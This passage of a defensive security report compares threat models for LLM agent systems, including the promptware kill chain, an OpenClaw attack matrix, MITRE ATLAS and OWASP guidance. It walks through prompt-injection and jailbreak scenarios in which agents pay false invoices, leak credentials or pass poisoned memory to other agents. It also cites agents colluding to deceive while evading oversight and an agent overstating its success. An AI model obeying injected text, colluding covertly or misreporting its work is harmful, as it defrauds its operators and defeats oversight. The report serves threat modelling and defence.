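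Suppose an attacker wants the purchasing agent to pay a false invoice for $5,000. If the developer has told the model to refuse invoices that match no order, the attacker has to overcome the refusal, which is privilege escalation as Brodt and colleagues define it. If the model pays any invoice that looks plausible, the attacker only has to misuse the agent's existing permissions. If the agent's credentials only cover payments up to $1,000, the attacker needs different credentials or a higher limit, which is privilege escalation in MITRE's sense.

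Training the model to refuse more reliably would help in the first situation and perhaps the second, but it would do nothing about stolen credentials. Schneier and colleagues compare jailbreaking to moving from a standard user account to an administrator account. The comparison is loose because an administrator can open files that a standard user cannot, while an agent whose model has stopped refusing still has the same credentials and payment limit. A team should therefore write "model refusal overcome" or "new permission gained" in its threat model, because "privilege escalation" alone could mean either.

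### How far the documented attacks went

The 36 cases date from February 2023 to January 2026 and include both real incidents and demonstrations by researchers.

| Period | Cases | Two or three stages | Four stages | Five stages | Cases with lateral movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| All | 36 | 14 | 13 | 9 | 11 |

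No attack had more than five of the seven stages. Brodt and colleagues give three different totals for attacks with four or more stages. The introduction has "at least fifteen" and the abstract "at least twenty-one", while their table of stages by period adds up to 22. The table is the best source because a count of the individual cases also comes to 22. Fifteen matches the number of cases from 2025 and January 2026 alone, so it may have been meant for that period.

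Attacks now have more stages, but most of the increase came between 2023 and 2024. The average rose from about 2.7 stages in 2023, based on only three cases, to 3.8 in 2024 and 4.0 in the last period. Lateral movement occurred in none of the 3 cases in 2023, 3 of 12 (25%) in 2024 and 8 of 21 (38%) in the last period. Brodt and colleagues conclude that persistence and lateral movement have become standard parts of these attacks. Their conclusion is fair for persistence, which occurred in 12 of the 21 latest cases, but too strong for lateral movement, which most of them lacked. If the researchers had classified three of the eight cases with lateral movement differently, its share would not have risen after 2024.

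The totals also depend on how the stages were assigned. For three of the attacks with four stages, the entry under privilege escalation describes an application that retrieved data or called a tool automatically, and it is hard to see which refusal the attacker had to overcome. Without that stage, these attacks would have three stages each and the total would fall from 22 to 19. The trend would remain, but a difference of one or two stages between particular attacks means little.

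The choice of cases is another reason for caution. Brodt and colleagues selected prominent ones, and researchers have an incentive to demonstrate something new, such as the first attack with remote control. The figures are therefore better evidence of what is possible than of what companies typically face. The targets also changed, as seven of the 21 latest cases involved coding assistants and none of the earlier cases did. These assistants can often run code and reach sensitive credentials, so an attacker can do more after getting in.

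The number of stages in an attack does not indicate how serious it is. In November 2024, somebody used an attack with only three stages to persuade Freysa, an agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, to transfer $47,000. Brodt and colleagues describe this as the first real financial loss from promptware.

### The OpenClaw matrix

The promptware chain applies to language-model applications in general, so each team has to decide which of its system's components each stage involves. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) does this for one system. OpenClaw is an open-source agent program that takes requests through messaging services such as Telegram and Slack, and can run commands, edit files and control a browser on its user's computer. The analysis, posted in March 2026 and extended in April, covers 470 security advisories (notices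 of flaws) from the end of January to mid-April.

Each row of the matrix is an attack surface, which is an interface where an attacker can interact with the system, and each column is a stage of the attack. A dot means that an attacker can exploit that surface at that stage.

| Attack surface | Initial access | Context manipulation | Execution | Credential access | Privilege escalation | Impact |
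|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel input (messages from outside) | • | • | | | | |
| Plugin and skill distribution (add-ons) | • | • | | | | • |
| Agent context window (all the text the model processes) | | • | • | | | |
| Gateway (the hub that connects the other parts) | | | • | • | • | |
| Tool dispatch (where the model's choice becomes a tool call) | | | • | | • | • |
| Execution policy (rules on which commands may run) | | | | | • | • |
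| Container boundary (the isolated area for running tools) | | | | | • | • |
| Host operating system | | | | | | • |
| Model provider's interface | | • | • | | | |
| Communication between agents | • | • | • | • | • | • |

"Execution" here means that the agent makes tool calls it would not otherwise have made. "Credential access" means obtaining keys or tokens that grant access beyond the agent's original permissions. Suwansathit and colleagues use "privilege escalation" roughly as MITRE does, to mean gaining the ability to run things that the system previously forbade. They add that attackers of agent systems often do this by changing the rules on what the agent may run.

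Each row shows the stages at which an attacker could use one component. The row for channel input has dots only under initial access and context manipulation, so the team responsible should concentrate on who can send messages and what the messages contain. In thirteen of the advisories, OpenClaw recognised permitted senders by a display name or username, which people can change. The fix was to identify senders by the permanent account numbers that the messaging services assign.

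Each column shows the components where a team could try to stop one stage of an attack. The three surfaces with a dot under initial access are channel input, add-ons and communication between agents. A company that wants to keep hostile content out therefore has to protect all three, and a filter on incoming messages would miss a malicious add-on. Six surfaces have a dot under impact, which suggests that no single control could prevent every harmful outcome.

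A team can also trace a path from one cell to another. Suwansathit and colleagues describe three flaws in the gateway and in the program that runs commands on the user's computer. Each was rated moderate or high on its own, but together they gave an attacker a complete route from a tool call to running code on that computer. A team that ranked the flaws separately could have postponed fixing one without realising that it completed the route.

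The dots do not show how common or serious the flaws are. The gateway has three dots and 121 of the 470 advisories, while communication between agents has all six dots and one advisory. Suwansathit and colleagues explain that the matrix is meant to look ahead and that the low advisory count reflects how new this attack surface is. They also expect one compromised agent to pass misleading content to others, letting an attack repeat every stage elsewhere. This is plausible, but the row that matters most for a multi-agent system is largely a forecast, because one advisory is too little evidence for six dots.

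The matrix also leaves some cells empty where researchers have found flaws. Suwansathit and colleagues report message adapters that leaked credentials and a flaw that let a tool call disclose an authentication token, yet neither channel input nor tool dispatch has a dot under credential access. MITRE (2026) also found credential theft through an agent's tools in its own investigation of four OpenClaw incidents. A team that copies the matrix for another system should investigate the empty cells as well.

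### Why context manipulation has its own stage

Suwansathit and colleagues took five of their six stages from MITRE's ATT&CK and added the sixth, context manipulation. At this stage the attacker corrupts the information the model uses to choose its next action, but has not yet run any code or broken any rule. If the purchasing agent's model accepts a false statement that a supplier has changed its bank account, it may request a payment to the new account. The software that checks payments would then receive an ordinary request from an authorised agent.

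They argue that ATT&CK has no equivalent because conventional software has no language model between input and action. The extra stage also fills a gap in the promptware chain, where initial access ends once the instructions are in the model's context and privilege escalation applies only if the model would have refused. If the model simply accepts a false statement, the chain has no stage for what happens between initial access and the final action. The missing stage matters to a team placing safeguards because labelling the source of each piece of text or comparing a claim with independent records would belong there.

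Suwansathit and colleagues also argue that conventional rules on what an agent may do cannot deal with this stage by themselves, because such rules do not depend on why the agent made a request. They are right that these rules cannot detect the attack, but a rule that allows payments only to accounts a person has already verified would still prevent harm, as would a spending limit.

### How both schemes compare with ATLAS

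MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2026), or ATLAS, is the AI counterpart of ATT&CK. It dates from 2020 and covers much more than agents, including model theft and training data poisoning. Version 2026.07 has sixteen tactics, fourteen of which correspond to tactics in ATT&CK. The other two, gaining access to a model and preparing an attack tailored to it, are specific to AI.

The table compares the three schemes by what happens in the attack, since the names of the stages are unreliable.

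| What happens | Promptware chain | OpenClaw matrix | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker studies the system before entry | No stage | No stage | Reconnaissance |
| Hostile content enters the system | Initial access | Initial access | Initial access |
| The content misleads the model | Initial access, plus privilege escalation if the model would refuse | Context manipulation | Execution |
| The attacker learns what is within reach after entry | Reconnaissance | No stage | Discovery |
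| The attacker obtains credentials | No separate stage | Credential access | Credential access |
| The attacker gains new permissions | No separate stage | Privilege escalation | Privilege escalation |
| The attacker keeps a foothold | Persistence | No separate stage | Persistence |
| The attacker sends new instructions | Command and control | No stage | Command and control |
| The attack spreads | Lateral movement | A row instead of a stage | Lateral movement |
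| The attacker achieves the aim | Actions on objective | Impact | Collection, exfiltration and impact |

ATLAS resolves the confusion over reconnaissance by having one tactic for gathering information before entry and another, called discovery, for gathering it afterwards. A team that adopts the promptware chain could call its third stage "discovery" without losing any meaning.

ATLAS is less clear about privilege escalation, because MITRE defines the tactic in the conventional way but also files jailbreaking under it. ATLAS therefore includes both meanings that the promptware chain and the OpenClaw matrix keep apart. MITRE also describes prompt injection as a possible way into a system but files it under execution, which it defines as running malicious code. The same misleading sentence in a supplier's email could thus belong to initial access, context manipulation or execution, depending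 on the scheme.

The schemes also differ in how they treat the spread of an attack. Brodt and colleagues treat it as a stage, while the OpenClaw matrix treats the connections between agents as a component that an attacker can use at any stage. MITRE added lateral movement to ATLAS only in October 2025. It explains that agents are attractive targets for attackers moving through a company's systems because agents commonly have more permissions than ordinary user accounts. A team working on a multi-agent system probably needs both the stage, to check whether an attack can spread at all, and the component, to examine every connection through which it could.

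ATLAS and ATT&CK now classify the evasion of safeguards differently. In April 2026, MITRE split ATT&CK's "defense evasion" tactic into "stealth" and "defense impairment", which roughly mean hiding from a safeguard and disabling it. Version 2026.07 of ATLAS still has the single tactic. The distinction would be useful for agents. In one of the OpenClaw incidents that MITRE investigated, an attacker could change the agent's settings so that it no longer asked its user for confirmation, which a team should record separately from an attempt to go unnoticed. Neither of the other schemes has a stage for evasion, and Brodt and colleagues deliberately treat it as possible at every stage.

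ATLAS's main advantages are that it is broad and regularly updated. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has moved to monthly releases and that a joint project with companies has helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, with wider coverage of agents. Each technique also has a maturity rating, which separates attacks that are merely feasible from those that researchers have demonstrated or criminals have used. The OpenClaw matrix has no such ratings. Frequent releases do add work, because a threat model that refers to ATLAS should state the version, and somebody has to check whether later changes affect it.

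The promptware chain is the easiest to use for a first pass through the purchasing system, because its seven stages fit on one page and people without security training can follow them. The OpenClaw matrix is a better format for recording the result, but the team would have to replace the rows with the purchasing system's components and add columns for persistence and for spread between agents. ATLAS is most useful afterwards, for looking up specific techniques for each cell and as a common reference when the team exchanges information with other companies.

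### Attacks that skip or merge stages

Real attacks often skip stages or combine several in a single step. Brodt and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that attackers may carry out stages at the same time and that the boundaries between stages are not always sharp. They still offer the chain as "a tool for structured thinking" and think it is mainly valuable for replacing the single label "prompt injection" with a more detailed account of how attacks develop. McHugh agrees that the stages are optional and need not occur in order, and advises against forcing an attack into a sequence.

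This is a good defence of the chain as a vocabulary, but a weaker one of the strategy that kill chains originally supported. Hutchins and colleagues could recommend blocking any one phase because the intruder they described had to complete all of them. In the promptware chain, blocking persistence also blocks command and control, but it does not stop an attack that needs neither.

Schneier and colleagues recommend assuming that initial access will occur and breaking the chain at a later stage. This approach offers fewer options in 14 of the 36 cases, where the attack had no reconnaissance, persistence, command and control or lateral movement. Three of the 14 went directly from initial access to the final action, and the other eleven had only privilege escalation in between. In these cases, once the hostile content had arrived, a defender could rely only on the model's refusals and on controls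 over the action itself.

The cases were chosen for their prominence, so 14 in 36 is not an estimate of how often short attacks occur. An attack can skip other stages, but it cannot do harm without a final action. Brodt and colleagues list human approval among the safeguards at that point, as does MITRE. Brodt and colleagues also list it for changes to an agent's long-term memory. The purchasing system's payment tool therefore needs its own safeguard, even if the team has already protected the inbox, the supplier records and the links between agents.

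## Following an attack from one agent to another

A team could test every agent in the purchasing system, find that each one keeps to its permissions, and still lose money to a false web page. The quotation agent may read and summarise any supplier's site, the comparison agent may update supplier records from that summary, and the ordering agent may pay whichever account the record shows. A stranger who publishes a false supplier page can therefore change which account the company pays.

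### Chains of permitted steps

Chu calls this kind of attack "semantic privilege escalation". An agent makes a series of tool calls, and the company has authorised the effect of each one, but their combined effect goes beyond what the company meant to allow. The attacker exploits no software flaw and gains no new permission, so software that judges each call separately will let them all through.

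Chu defines the attack for a single agent. When several agents make the calls, the attack is harder to detect because each agent's log may contain only part of the series. The definition also depends on someone having decided what the company meant to allow. A list of each agent's permissions doesn't record that decision, so the team has to add rules about combinations of calls. In the purchasing system, for example, a rule might prevent the ordering agent from paying an account whose details came from a website until the supplier has confirmed them by another route.

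Chu's example continues the case of HelpDesk-Agent, the support agent that saved a hidden instruction from a customer's receipt and later approved a $2,000 refund. HelpDesk-Agent now passes a ticket to a second agent, Billing-Agent, along with its contaminated memory summary. Billing-Agent treats the summary as authenticated because it did come from HelpDesk-Agent, but this authentication doesn't show that one sentence in the summary originally came from a customer's attachment. The instruction crosses one trust boundary when HelpDesk-Agent reads the receipt and another when Billing-Agent accepts the summary, by which point it appears to come from HelpDesk-Agent rather than a customer.

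An evaluator who tests either agent alone sees only routine tickets or refunds. Chu concludes that the failure lies in the connections between agents, and that strengthening each agent cannot replace controls on those connections. This goes slightly too far, because checking refunds against the original orders would protect Billing-Agent no matter who passed on the claim. The danger arises when an agent checks who sent a claim and assumes the sender checked everything else.

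*The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports that more trust between agents brought more risk in tests on 1,488 chains of interaction. Trust also speeds up coordination, so removing it entirely would defeat much of the purpose of using several agents. The paper treats trust as something a designer can adjust in three respects: how readily one agent accepts another's claims, which information and actions the trust covers, and how quickly somebody can withdraw it. A team could record these three settings for every connection on its diagram.

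### Misusing a procurement agent through a minor tool

The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner cyber agencies describe two hypothetical attacks that cross several trust boundaries. The procurement scenario is a confused deputy attack, in which an attacker uses a minor tool to misuse an agent with broad access. The agencies list their safeguards separately from the scenarios, so a team has to match the safeguards to the attacks. The table shows one way to do this.

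| Step | Trust boundary crossed | Design fault | Safeguard in the guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company gives the agent broad access to finance, email and contracts, and evaluates its permissions only at deployment | None yet | Excessive permissions that nobody reconsiders | Least privilege, with a central check of each request |
| An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow | Outside party to tool | Too little control over a component that the agent relies on | A list of approved tools and versions, with regular security checks |
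| The attacker sends the agent carefully worded requests | Tool to agent | The agent accepts requests without establishing whose authority lies behind them | Validation of tool responses and a clear hierarchy of instructions |
| The agent changes contracts and approves payments | Agent to finance and contract systems | These systems rely on the agent's identity and broad rights | Temporary credentials for high-impact actions, and human approval |
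| Other agents rely on the procurement agent's output | Procurement agent to other agents | Implicit trust | Strict controls on handoffs between agents |

The company considered the tool low-risk, which may have been fair for the tool alone. But the procurement agent acted on what the tool sent, so the attacker could use the tool to reach everything the agent could. A team should therefore rate each component by what it can influence, including through any agent that reads its output.

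Some of the guidance's other safeguards would help less than they seem to. For example, the agencies recommend that agents supply fresh cryptographic proof of identity before every privileged call. The procurement agent could still supply this proof during the attack, because its identity is genuine. To catch the misuse, the finance system also needs to check who originally asked for the payment and whether that party is allowed to receive it.

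Narrower permissions do not depend on this information. If the agent can draft payments but not approve them, no wording will enable it to approve a fraudulent one. But another agent or a person then has to approve payments, and the company gave the agent broad access to avoid that extra step.

### Moving from a scheduling component to billing

In the agencies' second scenario, an agent sorts customer support tickets and calls internal tools to retrieve account information. The attack begins with a scheduling component from another company.

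| Step | Trust boundary crossed | Design fault | Safeguard in the guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation adds the scheduling component and grants broad access at start-up | Outside supplier to support system | No thorough review of the component's privileges | Checks on the component's source, and only the access its task requires |
| An attacker compromises the component | Outside attacker to scheduling component | The excessive access now benefits the attacker | Isolation to limit the damage from a compromised part |
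| The agent calls sensitive account-management functions | Scheduling component to agent, then agent to account systems | The agent relies on stored authorisation decisions | A new authorisation check for each request, and credentials that expire when the job ends |
| The attacker reaches the agents for billing and refunds | Support agent to billing and refund agents | Poor segmentation, meaning too little separation between agents | Separate domains for high-risk agents, and authentication of calls between agents |
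| The attacker obtains data and manipulates finances | Billing and refund agents to customer data and money | The earlier faults leave these systems exposed | Automatic restriction of permissions after unexpected behaviour |

The system kept relying on its start-up decision after the attacker had taken over the component. A fresh check would probably have blocked the account-management call, as long as the rules did not allow a scheduling component to request it.

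In the procurement scenario, narrowing the agent's authority matters most because an attacker could do serious damage using that one agent. In the support system, the attacker moves laterally from one agent to others, so the priority is segmentation, which could contain the damage even if the first agent is compromised.

Segmentation cannot remove every path, though. A support agent must be able to send genuine billing problems to the billing agent, and the instruction in Chu's example travels along this kind of permitted path. The team should close connections the task does not need and then check what passes through those that remain. For refunds, the billing agent could accept a ticket number from the support agent but get the amount and the order history from the company's own records.

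### Tracing one false rule through several layers

OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (April 2025) applies OWASP's existing list of agent threats to multi-agent systems. It uses MAESTRO's layers and also covers threats that arise when something passes from one layer to another. According to *Navigating the Labyrinth*, HackerNoobTips' summary of the guide, the analysis considers four factors that make such threats worse: unpredictable model output, autonomy, agent identity management, and communication between agents.

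One of the guide's case studies concerns an agent that processes employees' expense claims. A community playbook retells it in MAESTRO's *Cross-Layer Threat Scenarios*, where the failure develops as follows:

1. In the foundation model layer, the model invents a company rule that expenses under $1,000 need no receipt. The real policy requires a receipt for anything over $25.
2. In the data layer, the system saves the invented rule in the agent's working memory. Later policy searches include this memory, and they return the rule because its wording resembles the question.
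3. In the agent framework layer, an employee claims $950 without a receipt. The agent finds the false rule, approves the claim and triggers the payment.

A human reviewer checks a sample of decisions, but this claim is paid before anyone sees it. This can happen without an attacker, although an employee who noticed the error could exploit it.

Separate reviews of each layer could miss the problem. Someone reviewing the model would list invented facts as a general risk. Someone reviewing the data store would protect it from outsiders but might not consider that the agent's own model could contaminate it. Someone reviewing the framework would see the agent calling the correct tool with valid inputs. To find the whole chain, the team has to follow the invented rule from where it appears to where it causes a payment, and check what assumptions about the rule are built into each part of the system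 that receives it.

As the playbook says, following an attack across agents reveals more than separate reviews do, but preventing the loss is easier than discovering the chain. Payment software that rejected any claim over $25 without a receipt would have prevented it, wherever the false rule came from. MAESTRO's *Case Studies*, another chapter of the playbook, supports this approach by recommending controls that work whether or not the model complies. It describes the case studies as plausible scenarios, not records of incidents, so they cannot show how often such failures happen.

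The expense case is also of limited use for multi-agent systems because it involves only one agent. The playbook attributes the failure to unpredictable output and autonomy, and the guide's other two factors, identity and communication, play no direct part. A team can extend the case by asking which other agents read the contaminated store. In the purchasing system, the comparison agent might invent a rule that a certain supplier's invoices need no order number and save it in the supplier's record. The ordering agent would then find the rule in a company record, with no sign that another agent had invented it.

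The playbook lists seven recurring patterns of this kind. One is the confused deputy, in which the user's limits apply at sign-in but stop applying once an outside system trusts the agent's more powerful service account.

### Where OWASP's Top 10 fits

OWASP announced its Top 10 for Agentic Applications at Black Hat Europe in December 2025. Security Boulevard's *OWASP Project Publishes List of Top Ten AI Agent Threats* (2025) reports that OWASP also released guides on governing and securing agents and an application for practising agent security. SC Media describes the Top 10 as a shared vocabulary for the ways agents can be compromised. A team can therefore use it to name each weakness in a chain and use the earlier guide to work out how the weaknesses connect.

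Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) covers most of the faults in the procurement and support scenarios. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* gives examples such as login keys kept in an agent's memory, confused deputies, and delegation that doesn't limit what the receiving agent may do. It recommends safeguards such as short-lived credentials, per-task permissions and a separate identity for each agent. Aikido sells security products, but its advice largely agrees with that of the government agencies.

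Insecure communication between agents (ASI07) concerns the messages agents send each other. The agencies warn that attackers could read, alter or forge messages, or replay old ones. In their analysis of the Agent2Agent protocol, Huang and Habler rate impersonation and inserting malicious content into messages as high risks. They also describe downgrade attacks, in which an attacker forces agents to use an older, less secure version of the protocol. Their remedies include timestamped digital signatures, connections in which both sides prove their identity, and a trusted registry of agents.

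These measures can establish that a message is genuine, but not that its contents are true. Chu points out that signing does not protect against harmful messages from a genuine agent that an attacker has compromised. Huang and Habler suggest requiring several trusted agents to endorse a message, which would help only if those agents checked the facts independently. If they all read the same false supplier record, they would probably agree.

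They also recommend tracking where the data in a message came from, which agents sent it and how it changed along the way. This suits the help-desk case better. If the summary had kept the label "customer attachment", Billing-Agent could have treated the instruction as a customer's statement. But the label would have to survive every rewrite by an agent, and summaries can easily lose such details.

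A single attack can involve several entries, so a team should keep looking after finding one that fits. Appendices in a separate OWASP scoring document relate its core risks to the Top 10 and to MAESTRO's layers, which should help teams that have already used one of these schemes.

### How failures cascade

A cascading failure, ASI08 in the Top 10, occurs when a fault in one component causes faults in others that depend on it. The agencies describe a hypothetical system in which closely connected agents plan, retrieve information and carry out tasks. A small fault in the orchestration makes the agents replan repeatedly and pass unclear tasks back and forth, until the extra messages and tool calls strain the system. Some parts then fail, and agents fill the gaps with invented output that other agents accept as true.

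A breach can begin when one agent selects a malicious or badly configured tool. The tool sends harmful instructions into the system and compromises another agent, which spreads false information and gains access to sensitive data. Because the breach starts as an ordinary malfunction, a team that considered only deliberate attacks would start its analysis too late.

The agencies recommend resource limits that interrupt long-running tasks, isolation, and the ability to return to a known working version of the system. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI08* adds circuit breakers, software that stops traffic between the planning agent and the acting agent when something goes wrong. PointGuard sells such a product. A circuit breaker suits the replanning loop, which produces a sudden rise in messages, but it may not react to a single false bank account number passed from agent to agent.

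Other cascades produce no unusual traffic. FINOS's *Multi-Agent Trust Boundary Violations*, guidance for financial firms, describes a compromised customer service agent that gives risk assessment agents manipulated information, causing systematic errors in credit decisions. A cascade may not require agents to exchange messages. In the OWASP guide's case study of ElizaOS, a framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency, several agents react independently to the same market signals and together crash a token's price. A diagram should therefore show whatever agents share, such as prices, budgets and records, as well as the messages between them.

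Chu cites an experiment in which a single manipulated image compromised more than a million agents as they relayed it to one another. The attacker did not need access to the channels between the agents, because each compromised agent passed on the harmful content in its normal output. Few companies will run that many agents, but the mechanism could work in a system of three. Chu suggests using models from different families, since content that manipulates one may fail against another. This would not help with a false but believable claim, which any model might accept.

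### Unsafe delegation and other gaps

In *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) compare the OWASP guide with research on multi-agent security and propose 17 additional classes of threat. They judge that the guide omits ten of these and partly covers the other seven.

The most important omission for permissions is unsafe delegation, in which an agent gains unintended powers because it inherits them from another agent or has a badly defined role. Their example is a verifier, an agent meant only to check other agents' work, which starts carrying out tasks with inherited permissions. In the purchasing system, the orchestrator might create a sub-agent to check orders and give it a copy of its own permissions. The checker could then place orders as well, and the company would lose the separation between placing orders and checking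 them.

Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt also describe the opposite problem, in which the verifier has too little power and a planning agent overrules its objections to force a risky action through. To prevent this, the payment software would have to refuse any order to which the verifier objects, regardless of the planner's instructions. Removing the verifier's inherited permissions would not solve the problem.

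Their claim that the guide does not cover unsafe delegation may be a little too strong. HackerNoobTips' summary of the guide includes a closely related threat, in which attackers bypass permissions by exploiting chains of agents with different authorisation rules, although it does not specifically mention inherited roles. The Top 10, published four months after their paper, comes closer to covering unsafe delegation, if Aikido's examples of identity and privilege abuse reflect the list accurately.

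The joint guidance goes further on remedies, calling for developers to define separate roles, such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", and to make delegated powers expire. It also says that agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and that any delegation should leave a record of who granted what to whom. For the order checker, this would mean a read-only role that ends when the check is finished.

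Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt report no experiments of their own. They call their approach anticipatory, meaning that they look for possible threats, including ones nobody has observed yet. Most of the experiments they cite concern ways to test a system. In NetSafe, researchers planted false or harmful content in some agents and measured how it spread through networks with different patterns of connection. Networks that scored better on a structural measure of safety lost less performance under attack. In TrustAgent, safety checks before, during and after planning reduced dangerous actions and made the agent more helpful. Neither experiment, as they describe it, tested whether agents inherit permissions unsafely.

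The table compares seven of the gaps. "Anticipation" means that Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt describe the threat but cite no experiment that demonstrates it.

| Gap | Example in the purchasing system | Coverage in the guide, in their judgement | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe delegation | An order checker inherits the power to place orders | None | Anticipation |
| Pressure from a planning agent | The orchestrator overrules the checker's objection | None | Anticipation |
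| Harmful tasks split between agents | Each agent receives a part that looks harmless | None | Anticipation |
| Covert coordination | Two agents develop a signal that a filter does not recognise | None | Related experiments on deliberate collusion |
| Drift in the goal | "Cheapest reliable supplier" becomes "cheapest supplier" | Partial | Anticipation |
| Spread of invented facts | The ordering agent accepts a discount that another agent invented | Partial | NetSafe's experiments on how false content spreads |
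| Misleading reports between legitimate agents | An agent overstates its success to avoid having its work reversed | Partial | Related experiments on deception in a game |

Chu's survey reports a 74.4% success rate for an attack in which pairs of agents coordinated deception while evading oversight. This shows that agents can collude when somebody sets them up to do so. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt are concerned about agents that develop covert signals by themselves, and the result is only indirect evidence of that.

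The lack of experiments matters less for unsafe delegation than for covert coordination, because a team can test its own system for unsafe delegation. In a copy of the system with no access to real money, the team can have the orchestrator create an order checker and then tell the checker to place an order. If the order goes through, the team has found the fault and does not need to know how common it is in other systems.

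## Working out which actions need human approval

A threat model shows how an attack could end in a payment or a deleted file, but not which of those actions should need human approval. Published work describes three ways to decide. A team can rate actions by the harm they could do, require approval at particular stages of an attack, or look for dangerous combinations of powers. All three rely partly on the team's judgement, which in the rating methods includes choosing the threshold for approval.

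### Rating impact, likelihood and reversibility

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners ask organisations to classify agents' actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and then apply suitable safeguards. For a payment by the purchasing agent, the company would ask how much a wrong payment would cost, how likely one is, and whether it could get the money back. The agencies give no scale, weights or threshold, so two companies could follow the advice and reach opposite conclusions about the same payment.

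Elsewhere in the guide, the agencies say that agents should not carry out high-impact actions without prior human approval, and they make no exception for unlikely harm. They consider human involvement particularly important where actions have high impact or are difficult to reverse, which suggests that either property can be enough to require approval. The likelihood of harm would then matter mostly for moderate-stakes actions. The agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree on those actions, and requiring human approval as well when the stakes are high.

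The agencies also want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when approval is necessary. An attacker who can mislead an agent about a supplier could probably also persuade it that a payment is routine.

Most of this is assertion. The agencies say approval matters because an agent's wrong decision could destroy important data, and they give a few examples of high-impact actions. They do not explain how to recognise others.

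### Scoring threats with the MAESTRO playbook

The community playbook has a more exact scheme, but it scores threats rather than actions. In MAESTRO's *Risk Scoring Methodology*, the team rates each threat's severity and likelihood on four-point scales, then reads the risk level from a matrix.

| Likelihood of the threat | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity | Critical severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
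| Unlikely | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Possible | Low | Medium | High | Critical |
| Likely or very likely | Medium | High | Critical | Critical |

The risk level determines how quickly the team has to respond. A critical risk blocks deployment until the team has dealt with it. A high risk needs a remedy within one or two sprints, the short work periods software teams use. The team may deploy with a medium risk if it documents its decision and already has safeguards in progress. A low risk only needs monitoring.

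A formula then takes account of existing safeguards:

Effective Risk = Risk Level × (1 − Implementation Status)

The risk level runs from 1 (low) to 4 (critical). The implementation status is 0 for no safeguard, 0.5 for a partial one and 1 for a complete one. If a threat has several safeguards, the team uses the highest value. A critical threat with a partial safeguard therefore scores 4 × 0.5 = 2, the same as a medium threat with no safeguard.

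MAESTRO's *Worked Example* applies the playbook to an invented system in which three agents take a programmer's proposed change to the live service. One agent reviews the code, another sets up the cloud infrastructure and a third tests and releases the software. The example does not calculate effective risk, so the fifth column below applies the formula to the example's safeguards. Residual risk, taken from the example, is what remains after those safeguards.

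| Threat | Severity, likelihood | Level from the matrix | Level stated in the example | Effective risk | Residual risk stated in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in a proposed change | Critical, likely | Critical | Critical | 0 | High |
| Excessive or unsafe cloud resources | High, possible | High | High | 1.5 | High |
| Passwords or keys in agents' output | High, likely | Critical | High | 0 | Medium |
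| Reviewers who approve without reading | High, likely | Critical | High | 4 | High |
| Compromised software packages | Critical, possible | Critical | Critical | 0 | High |
| Hostile code that runs during review | Critical, possible | Critical | Critical | 4 | Critical |
| Forged messages between agents | Critical, possible | Critical | Critical | 2 | Critical |
| Tampering with the record of cloud resources | High, unlikely | Medium | High | 0 | Medium |

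Three of the eight stated levels do not match the playbook's own matrix. Leaked passwords are rated high, but under the matrix they should be critical, which would have blocked deployment.

The four zeros are a bigger problem. Each of those threats scores zero because it has at least one complete safeguard. For hidden instructions, the only complete safeguard is a log of the agent's review decisions, which would help an investigator afterwards but would not stop an attack. The playbook describes the formula as a starting point and allows a team to count a safeguard as partial if it covers only part of a threat, which would raise the zeros to 2, 2, 2 and 1. Even so, a team that applied the formula mechanically could conclude that prompt injection no longer needed attention.

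### Where the example's approval rules come from

The example's main approval rules appear in the first phase, which describes the business, so they do not come from the scores, which are assigned in the sixth. At least one authorised reviewer must approve every release, and deleting infrastructure requires additional approval. These rules probably come from the company's change management policy, which the example lists among its requirements.

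Only one new approval rule in the example is tied to a scored threat, unsafe cloud resources. The proposed rule would require a person to approve any plan that changes network access rules, access roles or public connection points. The threat is rated high (3), and an automated policy check is partly in place (0.5), which gives the 1.5 in the table. Adding the approval step would reduce the effective risk to 0 if the team thought approval covered the whole threat, and would leave it at 1.5 otherwise.

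Even here, the score does not make human approval necessary. For a high risk, the playbook requires one safeguard that prevents or detects the attack and another that helps the company recover. Once finished, the automated policy check could meet the first requirement, and the example's own lessons recommend enforcing such limits in software instead of relying only on human review. The proposed rule is sensible because a public connection point can let strangers in, while an oversized server mostly wastes money. But that distinction comes from someone's knowledge of cloud systems, not from any number in the example.

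The scheme also has no term for reversibility. The example covers it separately with a rule that every release must have a tested way to undo it. In the purchasing system, a wrong delivery address and a wrong bank transfer could receive the same severity and likelihood, even though the company can correct the address at any time before dispatch. A team following the agencies' advice would have to record reversibility alongside the playbook's score.

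### How one estimate changes the decision

The threat of unsafe cloud resources has a likelihood of "possible", which in the playbook covers attacks that need moderate skill or a single control failure. "Likely" covers straightforward attacks that need only one missing control. These definitions overlap, so two competent reviewers could easily rate the same threat differently.

If the reviewer chooses "likely", the threat becomes critical, its effective risk rises from 1.5 to 2, and the company has to block deployment. If the reviewer chooses "unlikely", the threat is medium, its effective risk falls to 1, and the company may go ahead with a documented decision. The playbook sets no threshold for human approval. If the company set its own and required approval for any action that could bring about a critical threat, the same change to the network access rules would need approval if the reviewer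 chose "likely" but not if the reviewer chose "unlikely".

A simpler formula has the same weakness. Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, score ten threats to an agent that monitors a computer network:

R = P × I × E

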